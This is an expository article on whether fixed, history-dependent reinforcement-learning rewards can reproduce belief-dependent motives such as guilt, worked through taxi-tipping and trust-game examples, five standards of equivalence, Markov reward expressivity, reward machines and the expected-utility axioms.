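# Can history-dependent fixed rewards reproduce belief-dependent objectives?

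## Basic ideas of belief-dependent utility and reward

Psychological game theory studies agents who care about beliefs as well as outcomes. Economists developed it to describe motives such as guilt, gratitude, anger and concern for one's image. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, mostly uses a simpler model of motivation, in which a fixed rule assigns a number to what happens and the program learns to make the total large. A taxi ride is a standard first example of a situation where a person's motive does not obviously fit the simpler model.

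A passenger arrives in a foreign country and takes a cab from the airport. She feels guilty when she lets people down, so she gives the driver exactly the tip she thinks he expects. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020), in *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*, a survey of the field, write her utility as

(M − t) − θ · max(τ − t, 0)

Here M is the money in her wallet, t is the tip, and τ (tau) is the tip the driver expects. The first bracket is the money she keeps. The second part is her guilt, which is proportional to the driver's shortfall and is zero if he gets at least what he expected. θ (theta) is her guilt sensitivity. Battigalli, Corrao and Dufwenberg (2019), in *Incorporating belief-dependent motivation in games*, describe such a number as the money a person would give up to reduce someone else's disappointment by one dollar.

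Suppose she has 20 in her wallet and θ is 2. If the driver expects 3, a tip of 3 leaves her with a utility of 17. If he expects 8, the same tip leaves her with 17 − 2 × 5 = 7, even though only his expectation has changed. She would then do better to tip 8, for a utility of 12. Each unit she tips below his expectation saves her 1 but lowers her utility by θ through guilt, so she tips what he expects if θ is above 1 and nothing if θ is below 1.

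### Game forms, utilities and beliefs

A game form specifies who the players are, what each of them can do and when, and what material consequences follow, but not the players' preferences. People ordinarily call this "the game", as chess is the same game whether or not the players mind losing. The material consequences, usually money, are called material payoffs. In the taxi example, they are t for the driver and M − t for the passenger. A player's utility is separate from her material payoff and measures how much she values the result, taking into account everything she cares about.

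In traditional game theory, utility depends only on how the game ends. It is a function from Z, the set of all complete sequences of play, to numbers. Such a utility can still be unselfish. A player who dislikes inequality or gets a warm glow from giving has a traditional utility, because the way the game ended determines how unequal the shares were and how much she gave. The passenger does not have a traditional utility, because her utility from a tip of 3 is sometimes 17 and sometimes 7.

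The list leaves out a belief. The driver's expectation τ comes from his first-order belief, a belief about what somebody will do. The passenger cannot observe that belief, so she has to act on a second-order belief, her belief about his first-order belief. A utility is belief-dependent if it depends on anyone's beliefs as well as on what happens, and a game form together with such utilities is a psychological game.

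Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti began the theory in *Psychological games and sequential rationality* (1989). In their framework, a player's utility can depend on how the game ends and on the beliefs the player held before play began, including beliefs about beliefs to any depth. This covers the taxi example but not many other cases, as Battigalli and Dufwenberg argued in *Dynamic psychological games* (2009) with examples like this one: Cleo suddenly pushes Dan over, and Dan wonders whether to splash a bucket of water over her. He would rather forgive her if she was trying to hug him. His preference depends on what he believes after the push about her intention, and a theory limited to initial beliefs cannot represent that. The 2009 paper therefore let utility depend on beliefs that change during play, on other players' beliefs, and on what players planned to do. It also dropped the requirement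 that players be in equilibrium, where everyone's beliefs about everyone else are correct.

In a psychological game, the beliefs that enter utility are about play itself, so a theory has to predict them together with the behaviour. If passengers at an airport start tipping 10 per cent, its drivers will eventually expect 10 per cent, and τ will change even though no one's tastes have. Economists had long worked with a different kind of belief. In a game of incomplete information, players are unsure of one another's abilities or tastes, which are settled before anyone moves, and the modeller supplies the beliefs about them.

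Versions of the formula also differ in which belief they use. The survey puts the driver's actual expectation τ into the passenger's utility and lets her average over its possible values. The 2009 paper's version of the taxi example uses her average estimate of τ directly. The two methods agree when she is certain of τ but can differ slightly when she is unsure. Let θ be 2 again, and suppose she thinks the driver is equally likely to expect 2, 5 or 11. Her average estimate is 6, so she tips 6 under the second method. Under the first, her best tip is 5, because beyond that point an extra unit helps in only one case out of three. The difference is small, but it shows that a single number does not always summarise a second-order belief, which covers a range of possibilities.

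The taxi is a special case of simple guilt, which applies to any game form. Player i's utility is

i's material payoff − θ · max(what j expected to get − what j gets, 0)

with j standing for the co-player. Battigalli (2007), in *Guilt in Games*, a paper written with Dufwenberg, separates this from guilt from blame, which is a dislike of the other person's ending up with the belief that one has let him down. A passenger who drops her coins into a jar shared by many customers could suffer the first without the second, if the driver will never know who gave what.

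In the simple guilt model, an expectation counts whether or not it is reasonable. If the driver expects to get everything in the wallet, the formula (with θ above 1) predicts that the passenger will give him all of it. Battigalli and Dufwenberg acknowledge in their survey that this may be unrealistic, since she might find such a driver obnoxious and enjoy giving him nothing. They kept the assumption for simplicity. Other motives depend on beliefs through different formulas. For example, disappointment depends on a player's own unmet expectation, and reciprocity depends on beliefs that bear on whether the other player meant to be kind.

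### States, histories and rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment one step at a time. After each action it receives an observation and a number, the reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards behaviour that brings more total reward. Designers often make later rewards count somewhat less than earlier ones.

A history is the full sequence of actions, messages and observations so far. A state is a shorter description of the current situation that has the Markov property, meaning that once the state and the next action are known, the rest of the history doesn't help predict what comes next. In chess, the position of the pieces is almost enough to serve as a state, but a player may not castle if the king has moved earlier in the game, and the position doesn't show whether a king on its starting square has moved and come back. Chess programs therefore store a few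 extra bits alongside the board.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, or after each history. It includes what the agent would do in situations that never arise, so two agents may behave identically over some period and still have different policies.

A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action. A history-dependent reward is more general. It is a fixed function that assigns a number to each history, where "fixed" means that the number does not depend on the policy that produced the history. Two agents with the same history therefore receive the same reward, even if one was far more likely than the other to produce it. Other people's expectations of the agents also make no difference, unless those expectations left some trace in the history.

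Suppose an agent should lose 4 points for taking money after promising not to. If the state records only that it is now the agent's turn to take or leave the money, the reward cannot include this penalty, because the penalty depends on an earlier promise. If the state also records whether the agent made the promise, the penalty becomes an ordinary Markov reward. This technique is called state augmentation, and the castling bits are another example of it. In principle, it works for any history-dependent reward, because the designer can use the entire history as the state. But the number of states can then become very large. With ten possible events per step, there are a million possible histories after six steps. Practical methods therefore look for a compact record of the events that affect the reward. One such method uses reward machines, which are small automata that keep this record.

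A traditional utility is a history-dependent reward given once, at the end of play. A belief-dependent utility also depends on the beliefs of one or more players, and the rules of the game do not specify how to determine those beliefs from the history.

### A trust game with guilt

A small trust game from the survey shows the difference in a single decision. The truster moves first. If she does not trust, the game ends and both players get 5. If she trusts, the trustee either shares, which gives each of them 10, or grabs, which gives him 14 and her nothing.

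If both players care only about money, the trustee grabs, because 14 is more than 10. The truster foresees this and stays out, so each gets 5 when each could have had 10.

Now give the trustee simple guilt. Let q be expected sharing, the probability that the truster gives to his sharing. If she plans to trust, she expects a payoff of 10q. When he shares she gets 10, which is at least what she expected, so he feels no guilt and his utility is 10. When he grabs she gets nothing, her shortfall is the whole 10q, and his utility is

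14 − 10θq

He prefers to share when 10 > 14 − 10θq, or equivalently when q > 0.4/θ. He does not observe q, so he uses its expected value given that she trusted him. This is sufficient because guilt is linear in q in this game.

With θ = 1 the threshold is 0.4. The table gives the trustee's utility on either side of it.

| What happens after trust | Truster's payoff | Trustee's payoff | Trustee's utility, q = 0.2 | Trustee's utility, q = 0.9 |
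|---|---|---|---|---|
| He shares | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| He grabs | 0 | 14 | 12 | 5 |

Two trustees have the same available moves and the same money at stake, but different beliefs about what the truster expected. The first thinks she expected little from him, so he grabs, because grabbing gives him a utility of 12 and sharing gives 10. The second thinks she was nearly certain he would share, so he shares, because sharing gives him 10 and grabbing gives 5.

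The case q = 0.2 is slightly odd, though, because a truster with that belief expects only 2 from trusting and could have had 5 by staying out. If she cares about money alone and acts sensibly, she trusts only when 10q is at least 5, so the trustee can infer from her trust that q is at least 0.5. Dufwenberg named this inference psychological forward induction. A trustee with θ above 0.8 will therefore share simply because she trusted him, and a truster who can follow his reasoning will trust him. For q to be as low as 0.2, something else must explain why she trusted. She may have been generous or made a mistake, or an experimenter may have made the choice for her.

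How much q matters depends on how sensitive the trustee is. With θ below 0.4, he grabs even if she was certain he would share. With θ above 0.8, he shares whatever the value of q, provided he takes the truster to be sensible and self-interested. Between these values, his choice depends on q even with such a truster. At θ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.8. He grabs when q is 0.6, where grabbing is worth 11 to him, and shares when q is 0.9, where grabbing is worth 9.5. This middle range matters most when comparing guilt with a fixed reward, because there the fact that she trusted him does not determine what he will do.

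Using the figure 10q also assumes that the truster meant to trust. Battigalli and colleagues show, in a trust game with the same structure, that her expected payoff depends on her own plan as well as on her view of the trustee. With the payoffs used here, a truster who plans to trust with probability p expects 5(1 − p) + 10pq. If she planned to stay out (p = 0) but trusted by mistake, she expected 5, and the trustee's guilt from grabbing would be 5θ whatever the value of q. The formula 14 − 10θq holds when the trustee takes her trust as intended, which is the usual convention.

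Suppose a designer wants a learning agent to play the trustee with θ = 1, but may use only a fixed reward for what happened. Sharing earns 10. The history "she trusted, he grabbed" must earn the same number R every time. The agent always grabs if R is above 10 and always shares if R is below 10. No choice of R makes it grab at q = 0.2 and share at q = 0.9.

The designer can respond by recording more of the history. Expectations usually come from a promise, local custom, or what the truster has seen this trustee do before. Suppose trusters who have heard a promise hold q = 0.9 and those who have not hold q = 0.2. The designer can then add the promise to the state and set the reward for grabbing at 5 after a promise and at 12 without one. The agent now makes the same choices as the guilty trustee, but its reward does not include q. This substitution relies on promises continuing to produce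 the same expectations as when the designer chose the two rewards. Can a fixed reward based on a richer record always replace q, or can the expectation change while the whole record stays the same?

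## What counts as reproducing a belief-dependent objective

The promise-based reward led the agent to the guilty trustee's choices, at least while promises kept producing the same expectations. Whether that is good enough depends on how closely a substitute has to match the original, where the original is an agent with a belief-dependent utility and the substitute is an agent with a fixed reward. Five standards are possible, roughly from weak to strong:

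1. The substitute behaves like the original in one situation, with one set of beliefs.
2. The two rank all policies in the same order, as long as co-players' beliefs follow a fixed rule, such as q = 0.9 after a promise and q = 0.2 without one.
3. The two have the same best reply to every belief that a co-player might hold.
4. The game has the same set of equilibria whichever of the two plays it.
5. The two still behave alike after a change of partner, information or expectations.

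The standards are not strictly ordered by strength. Standard 2 concerns the whole ranking, while standard 3 concerns only the top of it. If the designer changes only one player's utility, meeting standard 3 also meets standard 4, because an equilibrium consists of best replies and correct beliefs. Standard 4 is a separate requirement when the construction adds players or reports, since these additions must also be in equilibrium.

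### Standard 1: one situation

A trustee with θ = 1 shares when q = 0.9, and so does an agent that receives a reward of 1 for sharing and 0 for grabbing. When q = 0.2, the trustee grabs, and the designer reproduces this by swapping the two rewards. The same method works for any deterministic policy if the designer assigns a reward of 1 to each action the policy prescribes and 0 to every other action.

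Rohin Shah used this construction in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), an essay on AI safety. He was answering the argument that a very intelligent system must look like a maximiser of expected utility and must therefore pursue goals. He pointed out that every policy maximises some utility over histories, even the policy of a robot that only twitches, so maximising some utility is a "vacuous constraint".

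The recipe has a small flaw when actions affect how long play lasts. If the prescribed action ends the game at once, the policy earns 1, but an agent that deviates and then follows the policy for two more steps earns 2. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) avoids this by assigning a reward of 0 to prescribed actions and −1 to all others, so no policy can total more than 0. If the prescribed policy is deterministic, it is the only optimal one. If it randomises, every other policy that sticks to the same actions is also optimal, so the reward cannot reproduce a strict preference for randomising.

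Rewards of this kind copy the policy, so the designer has to know what the guilty trustee would do before writing one. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) similarly objects that if goals are defined through behaviour, an agent has nothing left to compute, because achieving the goal just means executing the policy that defines it. Katja Grace, writing for the research group AI Impacts, replied to Shah that an argument about coherence can matter without ruling out any behaviour, if it makes some behaviour more likely. Similarly, a short reward that fits many choices would be informative, even though the existence of a reward that fits one choice is not.

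### Standard 2: the ranking of policies

Suppose that a promise precedes half of all games, that the trustee cannot influence which half, and that the truster always trusts. Beliefs follow the rule above. The table compares the guilty trustee's average utility with the average reward under the copying recipe.

| Policy | Guilt utility (θ = 1) | Copying reward |
|---|---|---|
| Share after a promise, grab otherwise | 11 | 1 |
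| Always share | 10 | 0.5 |
| Always grab | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| Grab after a promise, share otherwise | 7.5 | 0 |

The same policy scores highest in both columns, but the copying reward gives equal scores to two policies that the guilt utility ranks differently. This matters when the trustee can't follow the best policy. A trustee who never learns whether a promise preceded the game has to act the same way in every game. The guilt utility is then higher if the trustee shares, while the copying reward is the same whether or not the trustee shares. The promise-based reward does meet standard 2, because it equals the guilt utility in every case.

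Matching a ranking of policies is harder than matching only the choice of the best one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* counts two rewards as equivalent if they rank policies in the same order, and includes a small example with two states. At each step the agent can go to either state, so it has four deterministic policies: always go to the first state, always go to the second, stay put, or keep switching. For each policy, some Markov reward makes it the unique best. But Markov rewards can produce only 12 of the 24 possible strict orderings of the four policies.

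Arithmetic rules out the missing orders. The agent is equally likely to start in either state, and each step counts half as much as the one before. For any Markov reward, the average value of the two "always go to" policies therefore equals three quarters of the value of staying plus one quarter of the value of switching. So no Markov reward can rank both "always go to" policies above both of the others.

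### Standard 3: every possible belief

A penalty that does not vary with q is the simplest substitute for guilt. With a penalty of 10, grabbing is always worth 14 − 10 = 4 to the trustee who faces it. The guilty trustee still has θ = 1, and sharing is worth 10 to both trustees.

| q | Grabbing is worth, with guilt | Guilty trustee | Grabbing is worth, with the penalty | Penalised trustee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
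| 1 | 4 | shares | 4 | shares |
| 0.5 | 9 | shares | 4 | shares |
| 0.2 | 12 | grabs | 4 | shares |

The penalty matches guilt exactly at q = 1. At q = 0.2, however, the trustee who feels guilt grabs and the trustee who faces the penalty does not, so the penalty fails standard 3.

An observer could easily miss this difference, because the two trustees choose alike at every q above 0.4, and sensible, self-interested trusters stay out when q is below 0.5. Thousands of games with such trusters could go by without one in which guilt and the penalty lead to different choices.

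### Standard 4: the same equilibria

*Expectation vs. Reality* (2024), a paper on checking psychological games by computer, defines a psychological equilibrium as a profile of beliefs paired with a profile of strategies. The beliefs must match the strategies, and each strategy must be a best reply while the beliefs stay fixed.

With θ = 1, and taking trust as intended, the trust game has two equilibria in which the trustee does not randomise. In one, the truster is certain that he will share, she trusts, and he shares. In the other, she is certain that he would grab, so she stays out, and he would indeed grab, because at q = 0 grabbing is worth 14. (Psychological forward induction would rule out the second, but the definition does not include that inference.)

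No fixed penalty for grabbing gives the same set of equilibria. Only the trusting equilibrium remains if the penalty is above 4, and only the other remains if it is below 4. At exactly 4, the trustee is indifferent and both remain, but so do others that guilt excludes. For example, he could share with probability 0.7 and she would still trust. With guilt, this is not an equilibrium, because at q = 0.7 grabbing is worth only 7 to him and he would rather share for certain.

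Battigalli and Dufwenberg quote a similar point that the economist Matthew Rabin made in 1993 about his model of reciprocity. Two people each choose between the opera and a boxing match. In one equilibrium, both go to the boxing match. In another, the first goes to the opera and the second to the boxing match, and each accepts a loss to hurt someone who is being unkind. The second person goes to the boxing match in both equilibria, yet the first strictly prefers boxing in one and opera in the other. Payoffs that depend only on actions cannot produce both preferences.

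Belief-dependent payoffs can create multiple equilibria even when only one person acts, as Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti showed in 1989. The taxi passenger with 20 in her wallet and θ = 2 strictly prefers to tip whatever the driver expects. If tips come in whole units, each of the 21 possible tips is therefore an equilibrium, and her equilibrium utility ranges from 0 to 20.

### Standard 5: after a change

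Suppose the agent with the promise-based reward moves to a town where people promise freely and trusters have learned to discount promises, so that q after a promise is only 0.3. The guilty trustee would grab, because grabbing is worth 14 − 3 = 11. The agent still earns 5 for grabbing after a promise, so it shares. It met standard 2 under the old rule for beliefs but fails standard 5 under the new one. The designer could raise the 5 to 11, but would first have to find out the new q, and the reward was supposed to work without q. Experiments that switch a trustee's partner after a promise deliberately create this kind of change.

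Standard 5 also assumes that the original has a definite objective in the new situation. Battigalli and Dufwenberg call guilt a "portable" trait because the formula and θ can be applied to any game form. Reciprocity is less portable, because the kindness of an action depends on what else the person could have done, so a new option can change the motive itself. They regard the question of which cues trigger which motives in real people as largely unexplored. A person who behaves exactly as the guilt formula predicts in one setting may not do so in the next, so a substitute that departs from the formula there may still match the person.

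### The revealed-preference objection

All five standards assume that the original's objective depends on beliefs. Some theorists object that choices cannot establish this. In the revealed-preference approach, a utility function is a summary of choices, and economists should attribute to a person only what her choices could determine. This works fairly well for a utility over money. If a person's choices satisfy the axioms of expected utility, an observer who sees her make many choices between lotteries can estimate her utility up to its unit and zero point.

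Guilt makes this harder because utility now depends on an unknown state, namely somebody else's belief. Expected utility multiplies the probability of each state by the utility in that state, so a higher probability and a stronger feeling can have the same effect on choice. Consider three trustees who all share:

- one has θ = 1 and thinks q is 0.6
- one has θ = 2 and thinks q is 0.3
- one has θ = 0.6 and thinks q is 1

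Each loses 6 through guilt if he grabs, so grabbing is worth 8 to each of them. A fourth trustee loses 6 because he dislikes grabbing, whatever anyone expects. On this evidence, the notation doesn't seem to need the belief.

Battigalli and Dufwenberg reply that standard identification also relies on far-fetched auxiliary assumptions. They also cite work by Edi Karni and co-authors, who found axioms under which choices do separate beliefs from state-dependent utility. These axioms could in principle cover guilt, but other belief-dependent motives may remain unidentifiable. Battigalli and Dufwenberg consider this a pity, but a serious problem only for someone who bans every theoretical term that cannot be derived from observable preferences. They reject that view as a form of operationalism, the doctrine that a concept means no more than the procedure for measuring it. They also point out that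 their models predict behaviour in experiments, and that some of those predictions have failed.

The last reply seems the most useful. The objection is right about standard 1, where a single choice fits guilt and a fixed penalty equally well. It is much weaker at standards 3 and 5, where guilt and a fixed penalty predict different choices. It also doesn't favour fixed rewards. *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that when we don't know how rational a person is, their policy alone doesn't determine how to split their behaviour into a reward and a planning method. For instance, a planner that maximises a reward and a planner that minimises its negative make identical choices. Inferring a fixed reward from behaviour therefore also requires assumptions that the behaviour cannot supply.

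If a substitute met all five standards, no choice in the situations those standards cover would distinguish it from the original. The objection would then have merit, and showing any remaining difference would require other kinds of evidence.

### Data that separate two objectives

More observations of the same kind may not distinguish two objectives. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) measured how strongly a policy appears to aim at a given utility. In one experiment, the policies were optimal for a reward available on several squares, but they headed for the nearest ones, so they looked strongly directed at a narrower utility that rewarded only those squares. To distinguish the two utilities, an observer would have to block the nearest squares and see whether the agent goes to the others.

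For guilt, the equivalent is to change q. Suppose an experimenter credibly tells the four trustees above that q is 0.1. The three guilty ones now grab and the fourth still shares. At q = 0.3, only the second of the guilty three shares. At q = 0.5, only the third grabs, so a few values of q also separate the guilty trustees' sensitivities. The experimenter has to assign these values at random. If she only asks trustees what they think q is, those who already intend to share may report high values because they assume others expect what they themselves would do.

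She can also vary what the other person will learn. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) let people choose between dividing 10 dollars with a stranger and leaving with 9 dollars, in which case the stranger got nothing and never learned there had been money to divide. Someone who left could instead have kept 10 dollars and given nothing, or kept 9 and given 1. Concern for what the stranger thinks can explain leaving, but common models of fairness, which depend only on who gets how much, cannot. A fixed reward on histories could still fit the choice by assigning leaving its own reward, so the experiment rules out only some fixed rewards.

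Timing provides a further test. When one player proposes to keep 9 and give 1, the other may reject the offer, leaving both with nothing, out of dislike of inequality or anger at a disappointed expectation. A responder who dislikes inequality should give the same answer whether they decide after seeing the offer or commit beforehand. Anger should lead to more rejections after the offer, and Battigalli and Dufwenberg report that Aina and colleagues found this. Here too, a history-dependent reward could vary with whether the offer had already arrived.

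Some evidence comes from sources other than choices. Chang, Smith, Dufwenberg and Sanfey (2011) tested simple guilt with brain scans and also asked people about their feelings. A trustee who shares to avoid guilt feels none, so asking how guilty he feels would not distinguish him from someone who never cared about expectations. The researchers therefore showed participants their decisions again after the scan and asked how guilty they would have felt if they had returned a different amount.

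## What a reward on histories can and cannot express

As the trust game showed, a Markov reward can penalise a broken promise only if the state records the promise. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied such limits in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They imagined a designer, Alice, who can convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, only through a Markov reward. Alice cannot change the states, the actions or the discount factor γ (gamma), the number that multiplies a reward's weight for each step of delay.

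### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Alice's task can take any of three forms:

- A set of acceptable policies. The reward expresses the task if every acceptable policy is optimal and no other deterministic policy is.
- An ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked. The expected total reward has to put the policies in the same order.
- An ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. The total reward along each trajectory has to agree with the ordering.

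For each form, Abel and colleagues proved that some environment contains a task of that form that no Markov reward expresses. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, informally restate the result as if every finite environment contained a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward expresses. That is too strong, because in an environment with a single state, Alice can express any set of acceptable policies by giving a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest.

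The main counterexample has two states and two actions, and either action moves the agent to the other state. The acceptable policies are those that take different actions in the two states. It is easier to follow as a story about a trustee who first announces either that he will share or that he will grab, and then shares or grabs. Alice wants him to do what he announced, whichever it is.

Let a and b be the rewards for announcing sharing and announcing grabbing, and let c and d be the rewards for sharing and grabbing. The state at the moment of choice does not include the announcement, so c and d cannot depend on it.

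| Policy | Total reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Announce sharing, then share | a + c | yes |
| Announce grabbing, then grab | b + d | yes |
| Announce sharing, then grab | a + d | no |
| Announce grabbing, then share | b + c | no |

The two acceptable totals add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones. Suppose both acceptable policies are optimal with a total of 10. The unacceptable totals then also add up to 20, and since neither can exceed 10, each must be exactly 10. Any reward that makes the acceptable policies optimal therefore makes the unacceptable ones optimal too. Even if Alice only wants each acceptable policy to score higher than each unacceptable one, no reward can achieve this, because the two sums would then differ. The argument still holds if the trustee repeats the two steps forever, although discounting changes the four numbers.

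Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all of these settings, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets, and the share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists. A policy's expected total reward is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the pair's reward times the discounted number of times the policy is expected to produce that pair. Each of Alice's requirements is therefore a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and standard software can solve a list of these inequalities.

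### A reward machine for promises

The designer can remove the counterexample by adding one bit of memory to the state. This splits the moment of choice into two states, one for each announcement, and the designer gives a reward of 1 for a matching action and 0 for any other. Bowling and colleagues report that later work by Abel and others resolves the problem this way.

A reward machine is a standard format for such a memory. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) credits the idea to Toro Icarte and co-authors and defines a reward machine as a finite set of memory states, a starting state, a rule that updates the memory after each event, and a rule that gives a reward for each event in each memory state.

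For the trust game, two memory states are enough. The memory starts at 0 and switches to 1 if the trustee promises to share. Rewards equal the trustee's material payoffs, except that grabbing costs him 9 when the memory is 1. The figure of 9 is the guilt that a trustee with θ = 1 would feel at q = 0.9. (Whether people dislike breaking promises as such is a question for experiments.)

| Event | Reward if memory is 0 | Reward if memory is 1 | Memory afterwards |
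|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee promises to share | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Truster trusts | 0 | 0 | unchanged |
| Truster stays out | 5 | 5 | play ends |
| Trustee shares | 10 | 10 | play ends |
| Trustee grabs | 14 | 5 | play ends |

In the history "promise, trust, grab", the promise sets the memory bit to 1, and the truster's trust leaves it at 1. Neither move earns anything, and the grab then earns 14 − 9 = 5. In the history "silence, trust, grab", the bit is still 0 when the trustee moves, so the grab earns 14. The trustee takes the same action at the same point in the game in both histories, so the whole difference in reward comes from the bit.

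The machine also determines whether the agent should promise at all. Suppose trusters always trust after a promise and otherwise trust with probability p. An agent that promises will then share and earn 10. An agent that stays silent will grab whenever it can and earn an average of 14p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 9p, so promising is better when p is below 5/9. If the designer added 100 to both of the trustee's outcomes after a promise, the agent would still share after promising and grab after silence, but it would promise for any p. Knowing what the agent should do after each history is therefore not enough to determine the reward. For a similar reason, *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) starts from preferences that compare plans across histories, because separate preferences after each history do not easily yield such comparisons.

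### The cost of memory

The general method goes back to *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), in which Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove considered a robot that should be rewarded for delivering coffee only if somebody had asked for it. Researchers could already add the request to the state by hand, but doing this well took ingenuity, and *Rewarding Behaviors* automated it. The designer writes the rewarded behaviour as a sentence about the past, such as "the robot is delivering coffee now, and it has made no delivery since the last request". A program then works out what must have been true one step earlier for the sentence to be true now, and attaches the result to the state as a label. The labelled states form an ordinary Markov problem, and its optimal policies are also optimal for the original problem.

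Adding memory multiplies the number of states by up to the number of memory states, so one bit can double it. If coffee earns a reward only within ten steps of the request, the memory has to include a timer. If a trustee deals with ten partners and a promise binds him only towards the person who heard it, he needs a bit for each partner, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 memory states. Learning slows down because the agent rarely meets any particular combination of states. Abel and colleagues left history-dependent rewards out of their analysis partly for this reason. For some rewards, no finite memory is enough. A bonus for having kept more promises than one has broken, over a career of unlimited length, requires a count that can grow without bound.

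Recent work makes the machines easier to build. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) constructs them from a logic whose sentences can be partly true, so that an agent receives graded feedback along the way and not just a reward at the end. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) instead infers the machine from behaviour. Its algorithm looks for pairs of trajectories that half of the remaining candidate machines treat as equivalent, so a single answer about whether they are equivalent can eliminate half the candidates.

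### What more memory cannot change

Suppose cost is no object and the state contains the whole history. The value of a policy π is then

V(π) = Σ P(h | π) · R(h)

The sum runs over all complete histories h. P(h | π) is the probability that policy π produces h, and R(h) is the total reward along h. The policy affects the probabilities but not R, so the value is linear in the distribution over histories.

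Two policies with the same distribution over histories therefore always have the same value. In another counterexample from Abel and colleagues, Alice accepts one policy and rejects another that differs only in what it does in a state the agent never reaches. No reward on histories can express her preference, because both policies produce the same distribution over histories.

Linearity also means that no reward on histories can make a random mixture of two policies better than both of them. If one policy is worth 10 and the other 5, an agent that tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between them gets 7.5 in expectation. An agent whose utility depends on how predictable it is might well prefer the coin toss to either policy, because such a utility need not be linear in the agent's policy.

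The expected return from a Markov reward is linear in a coarser quantity, the expected discounted number of times each action occurs in each state. In the announcement example, an equal mixture of the two honest policies and an equal mixture of the two dishonest ones both have the trustee announcing sharing half the time and sharing half the time, so any Markov reward gives the two mixtures the same expected return. The mixtures produce entirely different histories, so a reward that depends on the whole history can give them different expected returns.

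Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, showed another way to express this task, which needs no memory but no longer gives Bob a single number to maximise. An honest trustee either announces that he will grab or shares, but not both, while a dishonest one does both or neither. Suppose each of these actions earns 1 point, γ = 0.9, and the two steps repeat forever. The dishonest policies then total 0 and 10, and the honest ones total about 4.7 and 5.3. Alice calls a policy acceptable if its total lies between 2 and 8. This separates the honest policies from the dishonest ones, but Bob now has to aim for a total within that range, whereas a reward maximiser would choose the dishonest policy that totals 10.

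### The axioms behind a reward

Bowling and colleagues approached the same limits from preferences. They start with a designer or agent who compares lotteries over histories, where a lottery is a list of possible histories with their probabilities. Four of their axioms are the classical ones of von Neumann and Morgenstern:

1. Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
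2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change their ranking.
4. Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences satisfy these four axioms if and only if they rank all lotteries by the expected value of some utility function on histories. The designer can turn that function into a history-dependent reward by setting the reward for each new event to the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. Preferences that include guilt satisfy the axioms as long as q stays fixed, because the history "trust, grab" then always has utility 14 − 10θq.

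A fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, takes us from there to a Markov reward with discounting. It requires that placing the same event t in front of two histories multiplies the difference between their utilities by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. A common first event may shrink the difference but may not reverse it. With all five axioms, utility takes the form

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

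Here r(t) is the reward for the first event, and it does not depend on anything else in the history. The discount may differ from one event to another.

The promise game breaks the fifth axiom when the events do not include the memory bit. Grabbing beats sharing by 14 − 10 = 4 without a promise but loses by 5 after one. The promise would therefore have to multiply the difference by −1.25, and the axiom does not allow a negative factor. If the events include the bit, "grab with a promise outstanding" and "grab with no promise" are different events, each with its own reward, and the axiom holds.

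Independence is harder to repair. Suppose a trustee prefers sharing to grabbing, and a coin toss is then added before the truster's choice. If it lands heads, the truster stays out regardless of his plan. If it lands tails, she trusts him and he carries out his plan. His plan matters only after tails, so under independence he should still prefer to share, however unlikely tails is.

A trustee breaks this axiom if he wants as much money as possible, as long as the probability that he grabs is at most one half. He ranks any plan that violates this limit below any plan that respects it.

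| Plan | Probability of grabbing | Expected payoff | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 0 | 10 | yes |
| Grab | 1 | 14 | no |
| Toss a coin between "share" and "share" | 0 | 10 | yes |
| Toss a coin between "grab" and "share" | 0.5 | 12 | yes |

He prefers "share" to "grab", but mixing each equally with "share" reverses the ranking, because both mixtures respect the limit and the one containing "grab" yields 12 rather than 10. This violates independence. He also violates continuity, because "share" ranks between the 50–50 plan and "grab", yet no mixture of those two is exactly as good as "share". The 50–50 plan alone is better, and adding any further chance of "grab" exceeds the limit. Bowling and colleagues show that constrained problems, in which an agent maximises one expected total while keeping another above a threshold, can violate both axioms in this way.

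More memory doesn't help this trustee, because his limit is on a probability, which no single history contains. It would help with a similar limit on what actually happens. If he may grab in at most five of his next ten games, a counter and a large penalty for the sixth grab will enforce the rule.

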